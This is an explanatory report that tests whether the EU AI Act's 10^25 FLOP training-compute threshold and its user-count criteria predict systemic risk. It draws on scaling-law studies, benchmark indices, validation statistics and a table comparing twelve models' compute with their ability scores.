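# Do training-compute and user-count thresholds predict systemic risk from AI models?

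## What the thresholds say and what it would take to validate them

Under a compute threshold, a developer who uses more than a set amount of computation to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra legal duties. A user-count threshold works the same way but is based on the number of people or businesses that use a model or service. Lawmakers use these easily measured numbers as proxies for systemic risk, which is hard to measure and is roughly the risk of serious harm on the scale of a whole society or market. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains a compute threshold and also lists user numbers among the grounds on which officials may place a model under stricter rules. Testing whether either number predicts systemic risk requires specifying what the law presumes from it and what would count as a successful prediction.

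### Two routes to systemic-risk status

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on example data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in this process. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Some of these models fall into a stricter class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission, the EU's executive body,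 enforces these duties. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

A model can enter the stricter class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, which may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. In making that decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

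A provider can rebut the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and because developers allocate computing resources in advance, it may learn this before training starts. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but it must supply the evidence. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. On this reading, systemic risk is a property of the model before mitigation, which affects what we can learn from harm records.

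Two American compute thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, uses the same figure to define a frontier model. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

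### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable damage to things like public health, security and fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale to the firms and people who depend on a model.

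This definition makes the threshold hard to test. High-impact capabilities are relative to the best models of the day, and the European Commission does not read the term as a fixed level of ability, so the same abilities could qualify a model one year but not the next. The definition also ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. If only those models can pose systemic risk in the legal sense, any good indicator of how advanced a model is will seem to predict systemic risk, even if advanced models cause no more harm than others. To avoid this circularity, a test needs a measure of harm, or of the ability to do harm, that researchers can establish without looking at a model's rank or training compute.

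The Act's preamble gives some idea of what such a measure would have to cover. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. It also lists more specific hazards, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. According to the recital, systemic risk increases with a model's capability and reach, and also depends on how autonomous the model is, which tools it can operate, how its provider releases it and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. Training compute does not directly measure most of these conditions. Two models trained with the same compute fall on the same side of the threshold even if one runs behind a monitored service and anyone can download and alter the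 other.

### User numbers in EU law

Annex XIII contains the AI Act's only user threshold for models. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes the two relevant criteria. Criterion (f) is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market. The law presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no figure.

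This presumption is weaker than the one based on compute. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP enters the stricter class unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, while one that crosses 10,000 business users has only met one of several criteria for a decision the Commission may choose not to take. At present, the duty to notify arises only from compute, not from user numbers. That includes compute that another firm uses to modify a model already in the class.

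The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. The AI Act sets no threshold at tens of millions of users. The 45 million figure applies to online services and is hard to apply to models, because one model can reach people through many services, and a chatbot company can replace the model behind its product without most users noticing. Röttger and colleagues make the same distinction. They treat a particular model version, such as one dated release of GPT-4o, as the object of regulation, and ChatGPT as a system that gives access to it. They suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk at millions of users, but they leave the exact figure open because there is very little public information on how many people use any given model.

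### How providers count training compute

For many language models a short formula gives the approximate count:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly four more.

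Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, uses the same figure for the model's pre-training, the long first run over general data. It estimates that supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from example answers, added only about 1%.

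Because the formula multiplies size by data, a smaller model can have a higher compute figure than a larger one. In one of the Commission's unnamed examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, a model with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23. The Commission's guidelines also include a second, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and only the smaller of these two models exceeds it. The Commission does not treat that threshold as conclusive. One of its examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

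Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. Erben and colleagues compared this method with the formula for 23 estimates and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24, a range that includes the threshold. This is a modest problem for a threshold that separates models by factors of ten.

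Which operations to include is a more serious question. The legal count covers computation intended to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. But in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the guidelines leave out the training of the larger model. A distilled model can therefore inherit ability from a parent trained with far more compute while its own count stays low. The count also excludes inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer its users, although current models can gain a good deal from thinking for longer. Validating the legal threshold requires using the legal count, but the statistical case for compute as a predictor, as Erben and colleagues describe it, is strongest for pre-training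 alone.

### The standard in Recital 111

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds, along with benchmarks and other tools, should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk" of general-purpose models. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation but imposes no duties of its own, so a provider could not escape its obligations simply by citing a low correlation. EU lawmakers nevertheless chose this standard for their own instrument, and the rest of the evidence should be judged against it.

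The same recital describes training compute only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", which is a claim about capabilities, not risk. In its guidelines, the Commission explains the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but concludes that a criterion that includes compute is the most suitable approach for now.

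Advocates of compute thresholds tend to defend them by comparing compute with other metrics. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can obtain it early, and outsiders can verify it. Erben and colleagues (including Heim) similarly call it the best available proxy for capabilities before deployment, but write that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". Both claims can be true, since the best available proxy may still be a weak predictor of risk. A regulator may have good reasons to use it anyway, but showing that compute is better than the alternatives does not show that it meets the standard in Recital 111.

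### From compute to harm

The claim that training compute predicts systemic risk assumes that compute helps predict a model's prediction error, that prediction error helps predict its general ability, that general ability helps predict its dangerous abilities, and that dangerous abilities help predict harm.

Language models learn largely by predicting the next token of a text, and prediction error measures how inaccurate those predictions are. Researchers have fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate this error to a model's size, data and compute. Erben and colleagues report a strong correlation at this point in the chain.

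The link between prediction error and general ability is less reliable. General ability is performance over a wide range of tasks, usually measured with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and performance as weak when results are combined over many tasks, though still useful for forecasting benchmark results, and as unreliable for any individual task. A regulator could measure general ability directly instead of inferring it from compute and prediction error. A report in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes condensing the results of many benchmarks into a few underlying scores and using them to identify high-impact capabilities.

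Dangerous ability is narrower than general ability and covers skills such as finding exploitable flaws in software or giving a novice effective help with a pathogen. General ability probably contributes to these skills, but each is more like an individual task than an average over many, and compute predicts performance on individual tasks least well. Training data and fine-tuning can also raise or lower a particular skill.

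For a dangerous ability to lead to harm, someone must have access to the model and a reason to misuse it, or the model must act harmfully on its own. The safeguards and defences in place must also fail. Erben and colleagues point out that the relationship between ability and harm changes over time. A model that is risky when it first appears may become less so as society adapts or defenders acquire AI of their own.

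A chain of this kind loses information as it gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each link depends only on the one before it, in a straight-line relationship with a correlation of 0.8, which is high for social science. The correlation between the first link and the last is then 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41, so compute accounts for only about 17% of the variation in harm. The real relationships are surely messier, but the arithmetic shows why strong evidence about compute and prediction error cannot substitute for evidence about compute and harm.

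User numbers enter the chain near its end, since a dangerous or faulty model can do more damage when more people use it. They may also matter where most of the chain doesn't apply. Röttger and colleagues are concerned mainly with biases in a model's answers, whose small effects could add up over millions of users even if the model is far from the frontier. A compute threshold could miss this kind of harm even if every link in the chain held.

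### Measuring a predictor

Validating a predictor means checking it against outcomes that were not used to build it and reporting how often it is right and wrong. Erben and colleagues believe that EU lawmakers probably chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. If so, the threshold's success in capturing those models does not help validate it. Later models, or outcomes that played no part in choosing the number, would provide a real test.

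Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous by some agreed measure, and a threshold flags 20 models, 8 of which are dangerous. A validation study would report that the threshold caught 8 of the 10 dangerous models, missed 2, and flagged 12 that were not dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The threshold makes two kinds of error. It misses 2 dangerous models, the false negatives, and it flags 12 harmless ones, the false positives. Three percentages describe its performance:

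- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the threshold flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless models that it leaves alone: 78 of 90, or about 87%.
- Predictive value is the share of flagged models that are in fact dangerous: 8 of 20, or 40%.

The threshold does better than chance, since 20 models picked at random would include only 2 dangerous ones on average, but most of the providers it burdens have harmless models. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a rule that flagged nothing would sort 90 of the 100 models correctly, compared with the threshold's 86, yet miss every dangerous one. Recital 111 does not define a "strong" predictor numerically, so a regulator has to decide how many harmless models it is willing to examine to avoid missing a dangerous one.

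Predictive value also depends on how rare dangerous models are. With 1,000 models, 10 of them again dangerous, and the same sensitivity and specificity, the threshold still catches 8 dangerous models but now also flags 132 harmless ones, so its predictive value falls to about 6%. If models that pose systemic risk are very rare, even a threshold with respectable sensitivity and specificity will mostly flag harmless models.

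A higher compute threshold flags fewer harmless models but usually misses more of the dangerous ones. A study of a single cut-off, such as 10^25 FLOP, cannot show whether compute is a bad predictor or lawmakers chose the wrong threshold, so researchers need results at several cut-offs. The same measures apply to user-count thresholds, such as 10,000 business users or some number of end-users.

Filling in such a table for real models is much harder, because the bottom row requires checking for danger in models that the threshold did not flag. The AI Act's evaluation and incident-reporting duties, however, apply to providers of models already in the stricter class. Those duties should gradually produce information about predictive value, but they will produce little about sensitivity, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never undergo the tests that would expose it.

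Safeguards also make thresholds harder to validate. If a provider finds a dangerous ability in a flagged model and contains it, no harm follows. An analyst who counts only the harm in incident records would then treat the model as a false positive, even though the threshold was right to flag it. Testing for dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched off avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether those abilities would lead to harm.

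Researchers have the fewest cases of the gravest harms on the EU's list, such as a mass-casualty attack with an AI-assisted weapon, and would not want to wait for more. They therefore cannot directly test whether compute predicts these harms. Instead, they have to test each step in the chain from compute to harm, starting with the link between compute and ability, where they have the most data.

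## Statistical studies of compute and model ability

Researchers have measured the first link between training compute and harm, the effect of compute on how well a model predicts text, better than the later links. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record how badly each one predicts the next token, and fit a curve to the results.

### Compute and prediction error

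The standard scaling law comes from a 2022 experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. It has the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the prediction error, or loss, averaged over the tokens of a text. N is the number of parameters (P in the formula for counting compute), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nothing can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error due to limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

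*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the constants Hoffmann and colleagues had published fit the data poorly, partly because the Hoffmann team's fitting software had stopped too early. Using 240 training runs recovered from a graph in the original paper, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366.

If a developer always divides compute between parameters and data to minimize error, the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate. Because compute is proportional to N × D, their sum is then proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), or about C^(−0.18) with these values. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible error by about 0.66, removing about a third of it. The table shows the results for four amounts of compute. The last column converts the total error into the average probability (strictly, the geometric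 mean) that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error | Total error L | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.215 | 2.032 | 13.1% |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 | 14.1% |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 1.912 | 14.8% |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 1.880 | 15.3% |

Under the scaling law, predicted error falls smoothly as training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible error, whatever the starting point. Two models trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but their predicted errors differ by less than 0.2%. Any reason for setting a legal threshold at a particular level of compute therefore has to come from something other than the scaling law.

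The table also extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest model and the largest dataset in the 2022 experiment would together have taken about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so 10^25 is at least 200 times the compute of any run in it. Within its range, the result has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice between them hardly affected the fitted law. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the same formula fits several sets of training runs with an R² of 0.95 to 0.998, where R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. However, its errors were roughly three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as within it.

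The scaling law also shows a weakness in the AI Act's compute count, since models trained with the same compute can differ in predicted error. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be best for its size, because small models are cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP to train. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, its predicted error equals that of a model trained with about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the best balance of size and data. The AI Act does not adjust for this, although some studies that relate compute to ability do.

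Hoffmann and colleagues used a single training recipe, whereas a regulator faces models from many developers and years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied a sample closer to what a regulator faces, with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. They measured prediction error on three standard collections of text and added terms to the scaling law that let models become more efficient each year. They tested about 90 versions of the formula, and their preferred version reached an R² of about 0.91 on models left out of the fit. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement over the period to greater scale and the rest to better algorithms, though *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has since argued that many of the algorithmic gains depend on scale.

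An R² of 0.91 is strong evidence that prediction error depends on how developers train a model. But it doesn't show how well compute alone predicts that error, because the formula also used each model's publication date, the split between parameters and data, and separate constants for each collection of text, none of which a legal threshold uses.

### From prediction error to benchmark scores

Most users want a model to answer questions or write working code, and few care how well it predicts the next token. Scores on such tasks have a floor and a ceiling, so they can't keep improving at a steady rate. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is flat while a test is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again once models get nearly everything right.

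A developer that controls its own training can forecast a large model's benchmark scores from smaller training runs. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-stage method. Meta first trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict the error on the text of benchmark answers. It then related that error to the share of questions answered correctly, also using data from its older Llama 2 models, and used the result to forecast the scores of its flagship model, which used nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest small run. A regulator comparing models from different companies can't rely on the models having been trained in the same way.

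David Owen's 2024 work on benchmark prediction addressed that harder problem. Erben and colleagues cite it for their finding that compute correlates weakly with average performance. Owen replaced each model's compute count with the smallest amount of compute that would have achieved the same prediction error, then related scores directly to the corrected counts. This correction would reduce the 70-billion-parameter model's count from 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^24.

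In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) adopted the same correction and compared compute with other predictors. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they fitted curves to the earlier models and tested them on later ones. Predictions from compute had a typical error of 10.2 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for release date, 8.0 for ratings from Chatbot Arena (a site where people choose the better of two models' answers), and 6.8 for a general ability score computed from the other benchmarks.

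Release date became the better predictor when the forecasts covered only the best models. These forecasts first predicted general ability, then used it to predict the benchmark score. The error was 8.2 points when they started from release date and 10.5 when they started from compute. These figures are noisy because few models were at the frontier, but they are a reason for caution about compute as a predictor. Newer models generally have both more compute and better training methods, so some of compute's apparent predictive power may come from the methods.

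Pimpale and colleagues also report that compute and general ability fit a straight line with an R² above 0.91. That figure covers only frontier models, those that no model with less compute outperforms. Selecting models this way guarantees a rising line and excludes models that performed poorly for their compute, which are the false positives that a threshold would produce.

### What larger samples have found since

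Two studies from February 2026 use far more models and give less support for compute as a predictor of ability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, adjusting for release period and developer, and then divided the explained variation among these three factors.

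Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, and for 45% among ten major developers. The full statistical model, which also included developer and period, had an R² of 0.53, so nearly half the variation remained unexplained. On average, ten times the compute would raise an AI model's score from 50% to about 69%.

After adjusting for developer and period, the model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match the model at the 90th percentile. That gap is larger than the tenfold difference between the EU and California thresholds. If the gap is as large near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an efficient model trained with much less compute than the threshold can match an inefficient one trained with much more.

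Mertens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that compute drives progress at the frontier, where they attribute 80–90% of performance to it. They got this figure by applying their fitted formula to the best models of two periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and the training compute of GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate with considerable uncertainty. The figure supports the view that record-breaking models need enormous compute, but it does not show that models with enormous compute are equally able. Another of their results suggests otherwise. When they split the major developers' models at the median, a tenfold rise in compute improved the larger models less than half as much as the smaller ones.

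In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of compute. This measure is better suited to a threshold than the average score. They used data on about 7,000 models and versions of models on six benchmarks. They fitted an S-shaped curve for this upper limit to the models of one period and checked whether the models of the next period stayed below it.

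The limit on scores at a given amount of training compute was stable on four of the six benchmarks, with the share of models under it within two percentage points of the target. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the expected score for the best models on MMLU-Pro was about 56%. Newer models kept exceeding the old limit on a hard mathematics benchmark and, to a lesser degree, on a test of following instructions.

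A regulator would want a stable upper limit, because it would mean that models below a given amount of compute cannot exceed a given level of ability. Some models above the threshold might be weak, but the regulator would miss few strong ones. However, compute improved the predictions only modestly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their curve with a single constant that ignored compute, their measure of prediction error on later models rose by only about a quarter. The limit also failed in mathematics, which is probably closer to the skills that worry regulators than the knowledge tests where it held.

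Most of this evidence also predates the models now on the market. Nearly all of the strongest models are now reasoning models, which use additional inference compute to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues left these models out, and Pimpale and colleagues did not account for the additional compute.

### A combined index of ability

Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so researchers have begun to combine many of them. The best-known result is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has one level of ability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, and that the expected score depends on the difference between them:

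score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. The estimated abilities of two models can then be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark.

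The method uses no information about compute, so researchers can fairly test whether compute predicts its ratings. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated that, within families of models that share a training recipe, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the same scale, so 0.39 units is a little over a third of the difference between them.

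That slope is based on twelve models, all from Meta. The gain from ten times the compute was 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family but 0.28 in Llama 3.1, and Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain the difference. With so few models, a regulator can't yet use the index to estimate how often compute would be a poor guide to the ability of a new model from another company.

The index seems sound as a measure of general ability. *Messier* (2026) fitted a similar one-number scale to a separate set of records of AI agents' work and ranked 74 models in nearly the same order. But combining so many tests makes the number harder to interpret, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out. The published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). These figures alone don't show what a model scoring 160 could do or whether it would be dangerous.

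### The ability measure proposed for the EU

The Joint Research Centre commissioned a simpler measure of the same kind for the AI Act. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, use principal components analysis (PCA), a standard technique for compressing many related measurements into a few. They took the idea from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), whose *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* applied it to language models. It works as follows:

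1. Run a varied set of models on several benchmarks and enter the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores vary more.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, which the method treats as general ability.
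4. Use the same weights to calculate a score for any new model.
5. Choose a reference model and presume that any model scoring at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

The worked example has 33 models and four benchmarks. A model's ability is the weighted sum of its four scores, written as fractions, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions; 2.60 for MMLU-Pro; 2.30 for MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test; and 1.98 for HumanEval, a programming test.

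GPT-4o, the illustrative reference model, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests. The formula gives it a combined score of about 0.98, or 0.99 before rounding, and that score becomes the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B gets 0.52 and would fall below this threshold, although its training used nearly four times the compute set by the EU's threshold.

A single number, the first component, accounted for 69% of the variation in the models' scores. The ranking was fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues dropped any one benchmark, about 4% of model pairs changed order, and randomly removing 20 of the 33 models had even less effect.

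They present the example as a proof of concept, and the data are too unreliable for it to be more than that. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. The table also credits the small Llama 2 7B with 73% on the hard mathematics test, well above GPT-4o's 48%, which is almost certainly wrong. A method that is stable under small changes can still give a regulator wrong results when the data contain errors like these, and a provider would have good reason to contest a classification based on them.

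If done carefully, the measure would add much information that compute misses. It reflects the effects of better data and fine-tuning, and it would identify a distilled model that has inherited its parent model's ability despite a low compute count. In tests by Pimpale and colleagues, a score of this type predicted performance on a benchmark not used to build it, with an error one-third smaller than that of compute. The measure also fits the legal definition more closely than compute does, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

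This measure cannot replace compute before training, when there is no model to test. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and they discuss how to stop providers from deliberately getting low scores. The main limitation is that the measure replaces only the first two links of the chain. None of the four tests measures whether a model can do anything dangerous, and Hobbhahn and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the method is suitable for identifying systemic risk.

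### Averages and single tasks

Combined scores are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. A model's score on any one task reflects both its general ability and peculiarities of that task, such as whether the training data contained similar problems. Averaging over many tasks largely cancels out these peculiarities.

Suppose that compute has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and that task-specific factors cause as much variation in scores on each task as general ability does. Compute then accounts for about 78% of the variation in average scores over 25 tasks but only about 40% of the variation in scores on a single task. These invented numbers show how Erben and colleagues can find compute useful for forecasting averages but unreliable for individual tasks.

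Real models are uneven in the same way. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's Claude models do better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability would suggest, and several do worse on a test that involves images. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis for the hard mathematics test, the gap in efficiency between models grew from a factor of 41 to 186. They suspect some developers concentrated on mathematics.

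Targeted training can greatly improve a model's performance with little additional compute. Erben and colleagues describe a benchmark of mathematical word problems on which only models with about 34 billion parameters had previously reached 80%. Researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic examples, and its score rose from 45% to 68%. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the model's original training, too little to push a model over any compute threshold unless it was already just below it.

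Many dangerous abilities are narrow, so a model with modest general ability could be dangerous if its developer, or someone who had downloaded it, trained it for one harmful task. Training compute predicts broad ability best, so it should be most useful for predicting dangers that require broad ability, such as those posed by a model that can plan and act on its own in unfamiliar situations.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

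A legal compute threshold could make sense even under a smooth scaling law if dangerous abilities appeared abruptly at some scale. Researchers have reported apparent jumps, called emergent abilities, in which small models fail a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that emergent abilities such as deception or strategic behaviour may carry systemic risk.

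Ruan and colleagues report that other researchers attribute the jumps to the way people measure performance or to having too few data points. Measurement could produce a jump if, for example, a problem has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the whole problem about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Its skill at each step improves gradually, but on a graph, the share of problems it solves stays near zero and then rises steeply.

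Too little test data can also hide gradual progress. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of 100 problems, the same as a model that cannot solve any. With more attempts or a finer measure, researchers can detect progress before the headline score rises.

These replies make emergence less mysterious, but they only partly solve the problem it creates for regulators. In real tasks, too, partial success often counts for nothing. An attack on a computer system that fails at the last step may do no damage, so a jump in complete successes can be a real jump in danger even if the underlying skills improved smoothly. To predict the jump, a regulator would have to know which underlying skill to measure and how much of it the task requires. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that forecasts are especially hard before benchmark scores start to rise steeply, which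 is when a warning would be most useful.

Even if some jumps are real, none of these studies ties one to 10^25 FLOP. The point at which an ability appears varies from task to task and can move quickly. On the word problems, for example, a model with 1.3 billion parameters came close to a result that had recently required 34 billion. Erben and colleagues cite newer research that puts the critical size for reasoning across a range of benchmarks at around 1.6 billion parameters. A fixed compute threshold could coincide with a jump in one dangerous ability for a while, but it would probably not do so for several abilities, or for long, except by luck.

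## How well the 10^25 line sorts real models

Statistical studies describe how ability rises with compute on average, but a regulator has to sort individual models. If 10^25 FLOP is a good dividing line, models above it should have high-impact capabilities and models below it should not. Enough models now have both a compute estimate and an ability score to check this roughly.

### Twelve models and their scores

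The figures below come from Epoch AI, which lists each model's estimated training compute, a confidence label for the estimate, and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column, calculated from the same data, shows how many points each model was behind the best-scoring model available when it came out.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Side of the line | Score | Points behind the leader |
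|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | Above | 125.8 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Likely | Above | 120.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | Above | 129.0 | 1.0 |
| Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | 9.3 × 10^23 | Confident | Below | 131.0 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | Below | 133.0 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | Below | 139.7 | 3.0 |
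| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | Above | 137.6 | 5.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | Below | 140.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | Above | 150.0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | Below | 148.4 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | Just below | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | No estimate | – | Unknown | 152.7 | 8.6 |

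DeepSeek-V3 shows how a large model can stay below the line. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the compute formula counts only those active parameters. V3 has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for each token.

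DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, less than six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.5. R1 scored two points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of GPT-4.5's estimated training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), also scored higher than GPT-4.5 and is below the 10^25 line.

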